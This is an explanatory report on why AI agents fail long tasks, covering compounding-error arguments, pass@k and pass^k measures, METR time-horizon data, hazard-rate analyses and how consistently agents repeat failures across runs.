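# Random slips or systematic planning deficits: why AI agents fail long tasks, and how far their failures protect against harm

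## Two ways for an agent to fail a long task

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal over many steps by taking actions with tools and reading the results. A step can be a web search, a file edit, a computer command or a message to a customer. The agent's trajectory is the full record of its reasoning, actions and observations in one run, in order. The trajectory differs from the outcome. For example, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes an agent that reports a flight as booked when the database may hold no reservation.

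Agents do much better on short tasks than on long ones. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent testing, found substantial progress in single tool calls, short web navigation and narrow coding tasks, but success on the parts of a task did not reliably carry over to the whole. There are two broad explanations. The first is independent slips, which are errors whose probability does not depend on earlier errors or on other attempts. If slips are the cause, long tasks fail more often only because they give the agent more chances to slip. The second is a systematic deficit, a consistent gap in what the agent can do, which causes the same kind of failure across attempts. The gap may be in planning, in the agent's model of its surroundings, or in recovery, the ability to solve the task despite an earlier mistake.

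An everyday task can fail in either way. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an online shop where agents serve customers, who may return or exchange items from a delivered order only once. Suppose a customer wants to exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order. In one run, the agent gets the customer's consent and files a single exchange for both items, but it miscopies a digit of the chair's item number and the wrong chair arrives. This is a slip, and the number will very probably be right on a second run. In another run, the agent copies every number correctly but files the exchange for the bed as soon as the customer confirms it. When it turns to the chair, the order is closed to further exchanges. Each action was valid when the agent took it, but the agent failed to work out how the first exchange would affect the second. An agent that does not look ahead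 in this way will make the same mistake when it repeats the task or serves other customers with similar requests.

A single trajectory rarely shows whether a failure was a random slip or a systematic deficit, since an agent may get a digit wrong out of habit or make a bad plan only once. The UK government's AI Security Institute analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from its tests because average pass rates leave out how agents behave and fail. Telling a slip from a deficit also requires running the task again.

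The distinction matters for safety because many harmful projects, such as a prolonged intrusion into a company's network, are long tasks. An AI's inability to complete them reliably gives some protection, or safety margin. If independent slips cause the failures, anyone who can pay for retries and checks can remove much of that margin without a better model. If a systematic deficit causes them, the protection lasts longer, until a new model or a human helper makes up for the deficit. Some attempts also end in terminal failure, where the agent cannot try again because someone has caught it or the loss is irreversible.

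### The arithmetic of independent errors

Suppose an agent gets each step of an *n*-step task right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and no later step can repair an earlier one. The chance of finishing without an error is then *p* to the power *n*. At 99% per step, that is about 37% over 100 steps and 0.004% over 1,000, or one run in roughly 23,000. The hazard rate, meaning the chance of failing in the next unit of task length given no failure so far, stays at 1% per step, so longer tasks fail more often only because they have more steps.

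Writing *e* for the error rate, 1 − *p*, the length at which success falls to one half is about ln 2 / *e*. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, puts it at about 70 units for an error rate of 1% and 700 for 0.1%. A tenfold cut in errors therefore buys a tenfold longer task. (The time horizon, the length of task in skilled-human time that an agent completes half the time, is a halfway point of the same sort.)

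Majority voting also removes most independent errors. If three copies of the agent vote on every step, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them err, which happens with probability 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. The agent then completes a 1,000-step task about 74% of the time, using only three times the compute. But if all three copies always make the same errors, the majority is wrong as often as a single copy, and the success rate stays at 0.004%.

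Voting helps much less when voters share even a small fraction of their errors. If each vote still errs 1% of the time but one error in ten strikes all three votes together, success over 1,000 steps drops from 74% to about 29%. Adding voters cannot raise it above 37%, because they do not remove the shared errors. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a general formula in which *n* voters whose errors have a pairwise correlation γ concentrate their vote no better than *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)γ) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.1, a thousand voters do about as well as ten independent ones. A larger vote still converges on the right answer, though more slowly, unless the shared cause makes the typical voter more likely wrong than right.

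### LeCun's argument and the reply to it

Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who was then also chief AI scientist at Meta, did much to make the compounding formula famous. On 24 March 2023 he spoke in the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* He also posted a Twitter thread about the talk, which the Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. A language model is autoregressive, meaning that it produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on those before it. LeCun argued that if each token has probability *e* of leaving the tree of correct answers, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. Training can reduce *e*, but he held that only a model that does not generate token by token could escape the decline.

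He made the same case in his July 2023 keynote at MIT's *The impact of chatGPT and other large language models on physics research* (2023), and used the same formula, according to notes titled *Objective-Driven AI*. In a Harvard lecture the following March, also titled *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". His next slide made another complaint, that language models do not plan, and he went on to propose systems with a world model that predicts the results of actions. The two diagnoses differ, because the formula describes a model that fails only through occasional slips, whereas a model that cannot plan would fail long tasks even if it never slipped. LeCun repeated his conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, and in April 2026, according to Brown University's *In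 lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

The algebra is correct, but Miranda points out that the conclusion depends on three assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. LeCun himself granted in a 2024 interview that independence is a strong assumption (recounted in Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*).

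Critics mostly attack the assumption that errors cannot be repaired. One reader of *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, commented that a model reasoning in writing can put down a wrong answer, notice it, and correct it. The probability of a wrong final answer then rises and falls again, which the formula does not allow. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) credits this observation to the writer Gwern.

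An agent's odds on a long task are much better if it can repair its errors. Miranda proposes an alternative model in which an agent moves between being on track and off track. If it leaves the track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10% per step, the share of runs on track settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or 91%, however long the task. The old formula gave 0.004% at 1,000 steps. Errors that can't be repaired still cause exponential decline, but at their own, lower rate. If only one error in a hundred is irreparable, the chance of avoiding all irreparable errors falls to 37% after about 10,000 steps, whereas the chance of avoiding all errors falls to 37% after about 100.

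Arbuzov and colleagues instead dispute the assumption that the error rate is constant. They argue that only a small share of tokens, about 9% in one measurement they cite, depends on distant context, and that the surrounding text makes the rest nearly certain. Reliability would then depend on the number of difficult decisions in a text and hardly at all on its length. They assembled this model from other people's findings and did not fit it to a single dataset, so it is more a plausible account than a measured one. It does fit the fact that models write coherent documents many pages long, which would be nearly impossible with a constant error rate of 1% per token.

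LeCun's defenders have a better argument than the formula. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter called Razied described a model that annotates a chess game and writes that the queen has been captured when it has not. Chess books do not contain that mistake, so the model is now continuing a text unlike its training data, and it treats its own error as true. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic* (2024) raises a similar possibility for multiplication, where a model that has already written wrong digits may go on as though the task required wrong digits. On this account, errors are not independent, because each makes the next more likely. LeCun's critics also reject independence, but their reason is that agents repair their errors. How the two effects balance in a given agent has to be measured.

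### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Repeated attempts at one task reveal a difference that an average success rate hides. Researchers measure them with pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all *k* succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because a shop needs its agents to be right every time.

Two agents can have the same average success rate of 50% but differ in how much they benefit from retries. The first has a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task. The second always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest. With ten attempts per task, the first agent solves 99.9% of tasks at least once but succeeds on all ten attempts for only 0.1% of tasks. The second agent scores 50% on both measures because retrying never changes its result.

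To estimate the measures, a tester runs each task *n* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate of pass^k is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes, C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The estimate of pass@k is the share that contain at least one success, 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). The tester then averages each estimate over all tasks. For a task with four successes in eight runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 6/28, about 21%, and the estimate of pass@2 is 22/28, about 79%.

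Real agents fall between the two imaginary ones. In the shop, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, succeeded about 61% of the time on one try and about 25% of the time on eight tries in a row. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, the rate for eight in a row would have been only 2%. The agent must therefore have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and almost never on others, with luck playing a large part in the rest. This mixture can also vary by type of task. On 48 tasks of one type in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once in three attempts on 54% and all three times on 31%. On 18 tasks of another type, it never succeeded.

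### What "systematic" can mean

People call an agent's errors systematic for at least three reasons, which call for different evidence and different cures.

Within-run dependence means that one error makes later errors in the same run more likely. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for it in some 7,000 trajectories in which 22 models attempted 108 office and software tasks three times each. For each task, Lee listed the tools that most successful runs had used. After a call to a tool outside that list, the chance that the next call was also outside it was 22.7 percentage points higher. An unusual tool is not always a mistake, and a difficult part of a task could produce two such calls without one causing the other, so the result is suggestive evidence, but not quite proof, that errors cause more errors. Lee also estimated that if the third of runs that had strayed furthest by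 the three-quarter mark were restarted at that point, their success rate would rise by 8.8 percentage points.

Recurrence, meaning that the same failure returns when the agent restarts the task from the beginning, is a separate matter. In Lee's data, 65.0% of model-task pairs failed all three times, 12.5% succeeded all three times and 22.5% gave mixed results. Three runs are few, though, since an agent with a 20% chance of success will fail all three about half the time. *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), a test with visual puzzles, restarted 24 failed runs under each of three conditions: with the memory of the failure wiped, with it kept, and with the agent's own written account of what had gone wrong. None of the 72 retries solved the puzzle. But when the researchers repeated 15 retries from this experiment and a follow-up, eight ended in a different kind of failure or at a different stopping point,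 so an agent can fail repeatedly without failing in the same way.

Repeating the same task also doesn't show whether the fault lies in the agent or the task. Anthropic warns that when a leading model scores zero over many tries, the task is usually broken. *ProbeAgent* (2026) addresses this with sibling tasks, which keep the condition behind the error but change the incidental details. It attributes a failure to the agent's behaviour only if the same error recurs in a large enough share of the siblings. In the shop example, a sibling task would have a different customer and different goods but the same rule of one exchange per order.

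Models can also share errors, with several making the same one on the same item, so that one cannot correct another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on voting. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Both papers tested questions with fixed answers, and errors in long agent runs may overlap more or less.

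An agent can have one of these problems without the others. A chance slip early in a run may spoil the rest of it and never happen again. The agent that files its exchanges one at a time may do so on every run, while another company's model checks the rule first.

### Which remedy works against which failure

| Remedy | Independent slip | Within-run dependence | Recurrence | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
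| Restart | Works, if another attempt is possible | Works, by discarding the spoiled record | Fails | Fails |
| Vote among copies of one model | Works | Works if the copies do not start from the same spoiled record | Fails | Fails |
| Verifier (a test, person or model that judges a step or a whole run) | Works, if the agent can then correct the step | Works if it catches the first error early | Finds the failure, but the agent may have no better attempt to offer | Works only if the verifier does not make the same error |
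| Another model | Works | Works from a clean record | Works if the other model lacks the gap | Fails |
| Further training | Lowers the error rate | Can teach the agent to repair errors | Can close the gap | Can help, if the training covers the error |

Voting across repeated samples calls for particular caution because agreement can look like evidence that an answer is right. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples strengthen the wrong majority. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports this effect on hard science problems. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to stand in for individual voters. Claude cast the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and using five runs represented the worst-served groups no better than using one.

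Better reasoning does not necessarily make voting more useful either. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of the open model Qwen3 on five sets of questions, with written reasoning switched on and off. With reasoning on, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often in all ten comparisons, which made the remaining errors harder to outvote. On one set of mathematics problems, the rate of matching rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model. But reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. The two effects roughly cancelled, so the overall gain from voting changed little.

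Adding a different model as a verifier helps only to the extent that its weaknesses differ. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models. After allowing for chance, the pairs with the least similar writing patterns shared about half as many errors as the pairs with the most similar, though they still erred together more often than chance would predict. A software test or a database check is often a better verifier because it does not share a language model's tendencies.

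Restarting an agent can help only if its surroundings are reset too. A tester can reset a simulated shop's database before the next run, but in a real shop the exchange of the pet bed has already gone through, and the order stays closed even if a new agent has a perfect plan.

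## METR's time horizons: does the risk of failure stay constant through a task?

If agents fail only through independent slips, their success rate should fall exponentially as tasks get longer. The best-known data for checking this come from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do without human help. Analysts have used the same data to argue variously that an agent's risk of failure stays constant, falls or rises through a task.

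### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. One of the longer ones, rated at eight hours, is to make a trading simulator run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the task's length. Each agent then tried each task about eight times. For each agent, the researchers fitted a curve of the form

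success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

where *t* is the task's length in human time and β sets how steeply success falls. At *t* = *h* the success rate is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the task and not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

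In 2025 the best model that Kwa and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, and the leading models' horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. These horizons are the length of tasks that agents could complete half the time. The tasks they could complete 80% of the time were four to six times shorter.

Progress has since become faster. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a horizon of up to 27 hours for the best public models. METR measured these on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, which it needed because its older set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

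The update also covered work that depends on judgement, where nobody can quickly check whether an answer is good. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Occasional slips would have spoiled only some of the designs, so the failure of all of them looks more like a systematic deficit. That deficit may not last long, since METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier models were "clearly below the bar".

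### What went wrong in failed runs

A success rate does not show why an agent failed, so Kwa and colleagues also read 63 failed runs and assigned each a single type of failure. About half of the runs were by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and the rest by o1, a later OpenAI model trained to reason at length before acting.

| Type of failure | GPT-4 (31 runs) | o1 (32 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an action that had already failed | 12 | 2 |
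| Abandoning the task or submitting unchecked work | 8 | 16 |
| Wrong mental arithmetic or reasoning at a crucial step | 6 | 7 |
| Unworkable plan or unsuitable tool | 4 | 6 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The newer model, o1, rarely got stuck repeating itself, which suggests that it had become better at recovering from errors. The other rows do not show that o1 had become worse at anything, because it solved more of the easy tasks and so its failures came from harder ones.

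Few of these failures look like pure slips. A wrong calculation at a crucial step might be one, but Kwa and colleagues note that very few of their tasks penalize a single mistake. Usually the agent could still have noticed the error and fixed it. Submitting an answer too early is the exception, because an agent cannot take it back in the largest of the three task collections. Half of o1's failures were of the type that includes early submission.

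### Ord's half-life

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), by the Oxford University researcher Toby Ord, suggests a simple explanation for METR's curves. It measures a task's length by the time a human would need, and proposes that an agent has a constant hazard rate: if it hasn't failed already, it is as likely to fail in one minute of the task as in any other. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and its time horizon would be its half-life, the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task.

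If the risk of failure stays constant through a task, the 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Judging by eye, Ord also found that exponential curves fitted the data about as well as METR's own curves, even though they have one adjustable number instead of two.

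Ord read this result as indirect evidence that a long task is a chain of subtasks, that failing any one of them can end the run, and that agents seldom recover from such a failure. People's success rates seemed to fall more slowly as tasks got longer. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded on about 6% of twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

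But even a perfectly exponential curve would not show that the failures are independent slips. The success rate would also fall exponentially, as Ord's model predicts, if tasks contained hidden obstacles, scattered at random and averaging one per hour of work, and the agent failed at every obstacle it met. About 37% of one-hour tasks and 14% of two-hour tasks would contain no obstacle, and the agent would succeed only at those. Retries would never help, because the agent would fail the same tasks every time.

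### A hazard that appears to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton, another analyst, fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It extends Ord's model with a second number, the shape *k*:

success rate = exp(−(*t* / *s*)^*k*)

where *s* sets the time scale. If *k* is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's exponential. If *k* is above 1, the hazard rises with time, as it does for a part that wears out. If *k* is below 1, the hazard falls, so that an agent which has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail in the next minute.

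Zhao (2026) reports in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that Hamilton estimated shapes between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and near 0.37 for people. With a shape of 0.6, the hazard drops by about a quarter each time the length of the task doubles. Suppose three workers with different shapes all succeed half the time on one-hour tasks. On four-hour tasks, the worker with a shape of 1 would succeed 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a shape of 0.6 and 31% for a shape of 0.37. On six-minute tasks the order is reversed, with success rates of 93%, 84% and 74%.

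These estimates changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, a post from February 2026, he wrote that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone did not persuade him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. The shape parameter had also changed little as models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard at every point in a task, but it declined at about the same pace.

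METR's original curve fitted the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, though. Ord preferred the Weibull only because he found it more plausible in advance.

### Why a falling curve need not mean a falling risk

METR's curve combines many tasks, and some are riskier per hour than others, so the overall failure rate can fall steeply even if the risk within each task is constant. Suppose that half the tasks have a constant hazard of 0.1 per hour and the other half a constant hazard of 2 per hour. In the first hour, the agent fails on about 10% of the safer tasks and 86% of the riskier ones, or 48% overall. The riskier tasks then make up only 13% of those still going. The agent fails on about 20% of the remaining tasks in the second hour, and on about 11% of those left in the third.

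Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao developed it into a proof that no horizon curve, however precisely measured, can rule out a rising hazard. In Zhao's model, each task has a risk multiplier *Z*, and the agent's chance of completing the task is exp(−*Z* (*t* / *s*)^*k*). The shape *k* now describes how the risk changes within a task, and the horizon curve averages the chance of completion over all the multipliers. Zhao showed that for every *k* at or above METR's steepness β, some spread of multipliers produces exactly METR's curve. No spread does so for a *k* below β, because the average multiplier would have to be zero and the agent would never fail.

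The curve therefore sets only a lower limit on *k*, since mixing tasks can only make the hazard seem to fall faster than it does. If β is 0.8, the hazard within each task may be falling (*k* = 0.8), constant (*k* = 1) or rising (*k* = 2), and all three produce the same curve. In one simulation, Zhao kept the hazard constant within every task but varied it between tasks, and a Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53. Hamilton's estimates for AI models therefore do not prove that any hazard falls. The difference between 0.6 and 0.37 does not show that people recover better than agents either, since a group of people with different abilities would also produce a lower shape.

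### What pairs of runs add

Running the same task twice gives information that the curve doesn't. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent completes 52% of one-hour tasks on a single run. If every task had the same 52% chance, two runs would both succeed 27% of the time. They actually both succeed 42% of the time, because the agent usually completes the safer tasks twice. The agent also completes 42% of two-hour tasks on a single run, because doubling the length of a task with a constant hazard doubles the total risk, just as a second run does.

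If the hazard rises during a task, a smaller increase in length doubles the risk. The task must be 1.41 times as long if the Weibull shape *k* is 2, and four times as long if *k* is 0.5. The chance that two runs of a task of length *t* both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/*k*) × *t*. Zhao estimated 1/*k* by comparing the success curve for one run with the curve for two runs both succeeding. A value below one suggests a rising hazard and a value above one a falling hazard, and this inference about direction does not require the Weibull formula.

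Zhao applied the method to METR's two public data releases. The older, TH1.0, has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer, TH1.1, has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. They share 155 tasks, so they are not independent tests. No model's 95% interval for 1/*k* lay entirely above one in either release. The data therefore gave no evidence that the hazard falls during a task, although they did not rule it out for every model.

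Zhao found evidence in the opposite direction for the strongest models. The table shows how many models with horizons of at least 100 minutes had intervals entirely below one, out of the models in that group for which an estimate was possible.

| Runs or tasks compared | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

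The comparison across batches matters because runs launched together may succeed or fail together for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a faulty server. This comparison gave values of 1/*k* between 0.24 and 0.43 for the five models in the older release, or a shape *k* between about 2.3 and 4.1. For GPT-5, the estimate of 1/*k* was 0.30, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.54.

The newer release gives weaker support. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Across the models Zhao could analyse in this release, the median 1/*k* was 0.66 for all tasks, 0.78 for tasks with measured times and 0.98 for tasks with estimated times. Both subsets gave higher values than the full set, so part of the apparent rise may come from combining measured and estimated times. Zhao gives this and errors in the human times as possible explanations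 but could not confirm either.

All these results depend on assumptions that cannot be checked with the data. For a given task, runs in different batches must be independent, and METR must not have rerun tasks in a way that skews the sample, for instance by repeating the harder long tasks more often. METR's formula must describe the overall curve correctly, and the spread of risk multipliers must be the same for short and long tasks. Violating some of these assumptions would make the hazard seem to rise when it does not, while random errors in the human times would tend to hide a real rise.

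Using *k* to describe what happens during a task also requires assuming that a two-hour task behaves like the first two hours of a longer one. METR's data cannot confirm this because they include no task at two different lengths.

### Compounding errors or a poor measure of difficulty

A shape above 1 has two possible explanations. Errors early in a run may make later errors more likely, which experiments that feed an agent its own errors test directly. Alternatively, the risk may not rise during a task at all. A task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for the agent, perhaps because it involves a technique the agent has not mastered.

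The hidden-obstacle example shows how the second explanation could work. The agent in that example either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, so two runs both succeed exactly as often as a single run does. Zhao's method would estimate 1/*k* as zero, the strongest possible sign of a rising hazard, even though the agent is just as likely to meet an obstacle in the first hour as in the tenth. The example breaks the assumption that short and long tasks have the same spread of risk, because long tasks are more likely to contain an obstacle. METR's success rates would not show that this assumption had failed.

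There is good evidence that human time is an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changed between tasks of 2 and 30 human minutes. Difficulty rose steadily outside that range, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

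Human time also depends on who does the work. In a small test on METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained it. Adding simple comments across ten files took a maintainer about five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half. The models never completed this task in about 30 attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more robust than any one model's horizon.

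This evidence makes the second explanation plausible but does not rule out compounding errors, and both may contribute. To separate them, Zhao proposes giving agents the same task at several lengths, running each version repeatedly, and deliberately inserting errors to see whether the agent recovers. For retries, the explanation matters less than the observation that attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together. This correlation makes the estimates of 1/*k* low and limits how much another attempt can help.

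### What this does to the 99% horizon

An agent that succeeds half the time is of little use for work that must be right, so many people want to know the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. METR does not report one. Measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Estimating it now requires extending a curve far beyond the data, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve.

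An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 23 minutes if its hazard were constant. METR's formula with β equal to 1 gives about 16 minutes, and a Weibull curve with a shape parameter of 0.6 gives less than a minute and a half. Ord reports that when both curves are fitted to METR's data, the Weibull estimate is a twentieth of the estimate from METR's formula, so he calls the 99% horizon "deeply uncertain".

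The choice of curve also changes forecasts. If every horizon doubles every 3.6 months, whatever the required success rate, then under a constant hazard agents would reach 99% success on tasks of a given length about 22 months after they reach 50%. With a shape of 0.6, it would take about three years.

A single 99% horizon can hide large differences between kinds of task. In the example with hazards of 0.1 and 2 per hour, the 99% horizon is six minutes for the safer tasks and 18 seconds for the riskier ones. For the mixture it is about 35 seconds, which doesn't describe either kind. Lower thresholds are also affected. An analysis by Jonas Moss, which Zhao cites, found that the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a typical task or the average over all tasks. An agent that seems unreliable on METR's full set may therefore be reliable on some kinds of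 long task, and someone using it can choose those tasks.

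## The same task run many times: how often agents repeat a failure

When an agent repeats one of METR's tasks, it usually gets the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's runs on a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. The figure would have been only about 60% if the runs had been independent and each model's chance of success had depended only on task length.

To calculate the 60%, they took each model's chance of success on each task, *p*, from a curve like METR's. The chance that *n* independent runs all agree is *p*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For four runs, this is 12.5% if *p* is 50%, 66% if *p* is 90% and 96% if *p* is 99%. The average over all pairs of models and tasks is as high as 60% because many tasks were either very easy or very hard for the model attempting them.

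Runs agree more often than predicted (83% against 60%) because a model's true chance of success depends on more than the task's length. Nguyen and Fithian assume that runs are independent given that true chance, so the gap does not mean that one run influences another. Suppose the curve gives a model a 50% chance on each of two one-hour tasks, but its true chance is 95% on one and 5% on the other. Four runs will then agree about 81% of the time on either task. The 83% is good evidence of recurrence, although it includes repeated successes as well as repeated failures.

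Some of this extra difficulty is common to all models, and some is specific to one model. Nguyen and Fithian's fuller statistical model gives each task a single difficulty for all AI models. They still had to add a correlation between runs by the same AI model on the same task, because task difficulty and the AI model's general ability did not fully explain the results. So one AI model may keep failing a task that another of similar ability can complete.

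### When the test causes the failure

An agent can also fail every time because the test is faulty. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the test that introduced pass^k, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was higher on those 26 tasks, but consistency did not reliably improve. A plausible reason is that a wrong answer key can fail an agent on every run, which counts as perfectly consistent.

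Shared equipment has a similar effect, as when a faulty server spoils a whole batch of runs. Zhao compared runs from different batches to check for this. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test for agents that manage computer systems, the testers repeat any attempt in which the environment fails to start. They don't repeat one in which the agent itself breaks the network, so an agent cannot get a retry by causing damage.

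Time limits can also make agents repeat a failure. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ScienceIDE*, gave agents one hour for each of 85 hard tasks in scientific software, and agents ran out of time in about 37% of attempts. An agent that needs two hours for a task will fail every time under this limit, but it may succeed if given more time.

Strict marking can produce the most misleading results. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts at that task, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the answer did not name the files that supported it, which the user had asked for. The agents repeatedly failed to follow an instruction, but this is weak evidence about whether they can plan.

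### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University stress how often results change between runs. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on the airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 tasks that require web browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. Their procedure was to run each task five times. Where they could, they turned off the random choice of words, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences that depend on how busy a server is.

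They score each task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, and average over tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always passes or always fails it, 0 if the agent passes it half the time, and 0.36 if the agent passes it four times in five. By this measure, agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently, and two years of new models brought only small improvements in overall reliability. The *Key Findings* summary on Princeton's current dashboard has the same conclusion.

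However, an agent that always fails a task scores as high on consistency as one that always succeeds, so the score can hide real progress. The dashboard page *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists an accuracy of 60.3% and a consistency of 0.795, while *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% and 0.829 for the newer model. Accuracy rose by about 19 percentage points, but consistency seems to have barely improved.

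The counts below are inferred from these scores, which fit three runs on each of the 26 clean tasks. GPT-5.2 had the same result all three times on 20 tasks, and GPT-5.5 did on 21. If each model's chance of success had been the same on every task, the figures would have been about 7 and 13. GPT-5.2 failed all three times on seven or eight tasks, and GPT-5.5 on only two or three. The newer model therefore improved mainly by solving tasks that the older one had always failed. The number of tasks with mixed results hardly changed, from six to five.

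Rabanser and colleagues also compared what agents did from one run to the next. One measure compares how often each type of action occurs in two runs, and another counts the additions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other. Agents chose similar actions each time but varied the order. GPT-5.5 scored 0.883 for the mix of actions and 0.815 for their order, and *Consistency on GAIA* lists one agent with 0.72 for the mix and 0.54 for the order.

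This is weak evidence for Rabanser and colleagues' view that agents need more stable planning. Two runs can contain the same actions in a different order, but runs with the same order must also have the same mix of actions, so part of any gap between the two scores comes from how they are defined. If an agent takes four different actions and swaps the middle two on its second run, it scores 1 for the mix and 0.5 for the order. The swap is harmless if the two actions were looking up a flight and looking up a customer, but it may be serious if they were asking for approval and making a payment.

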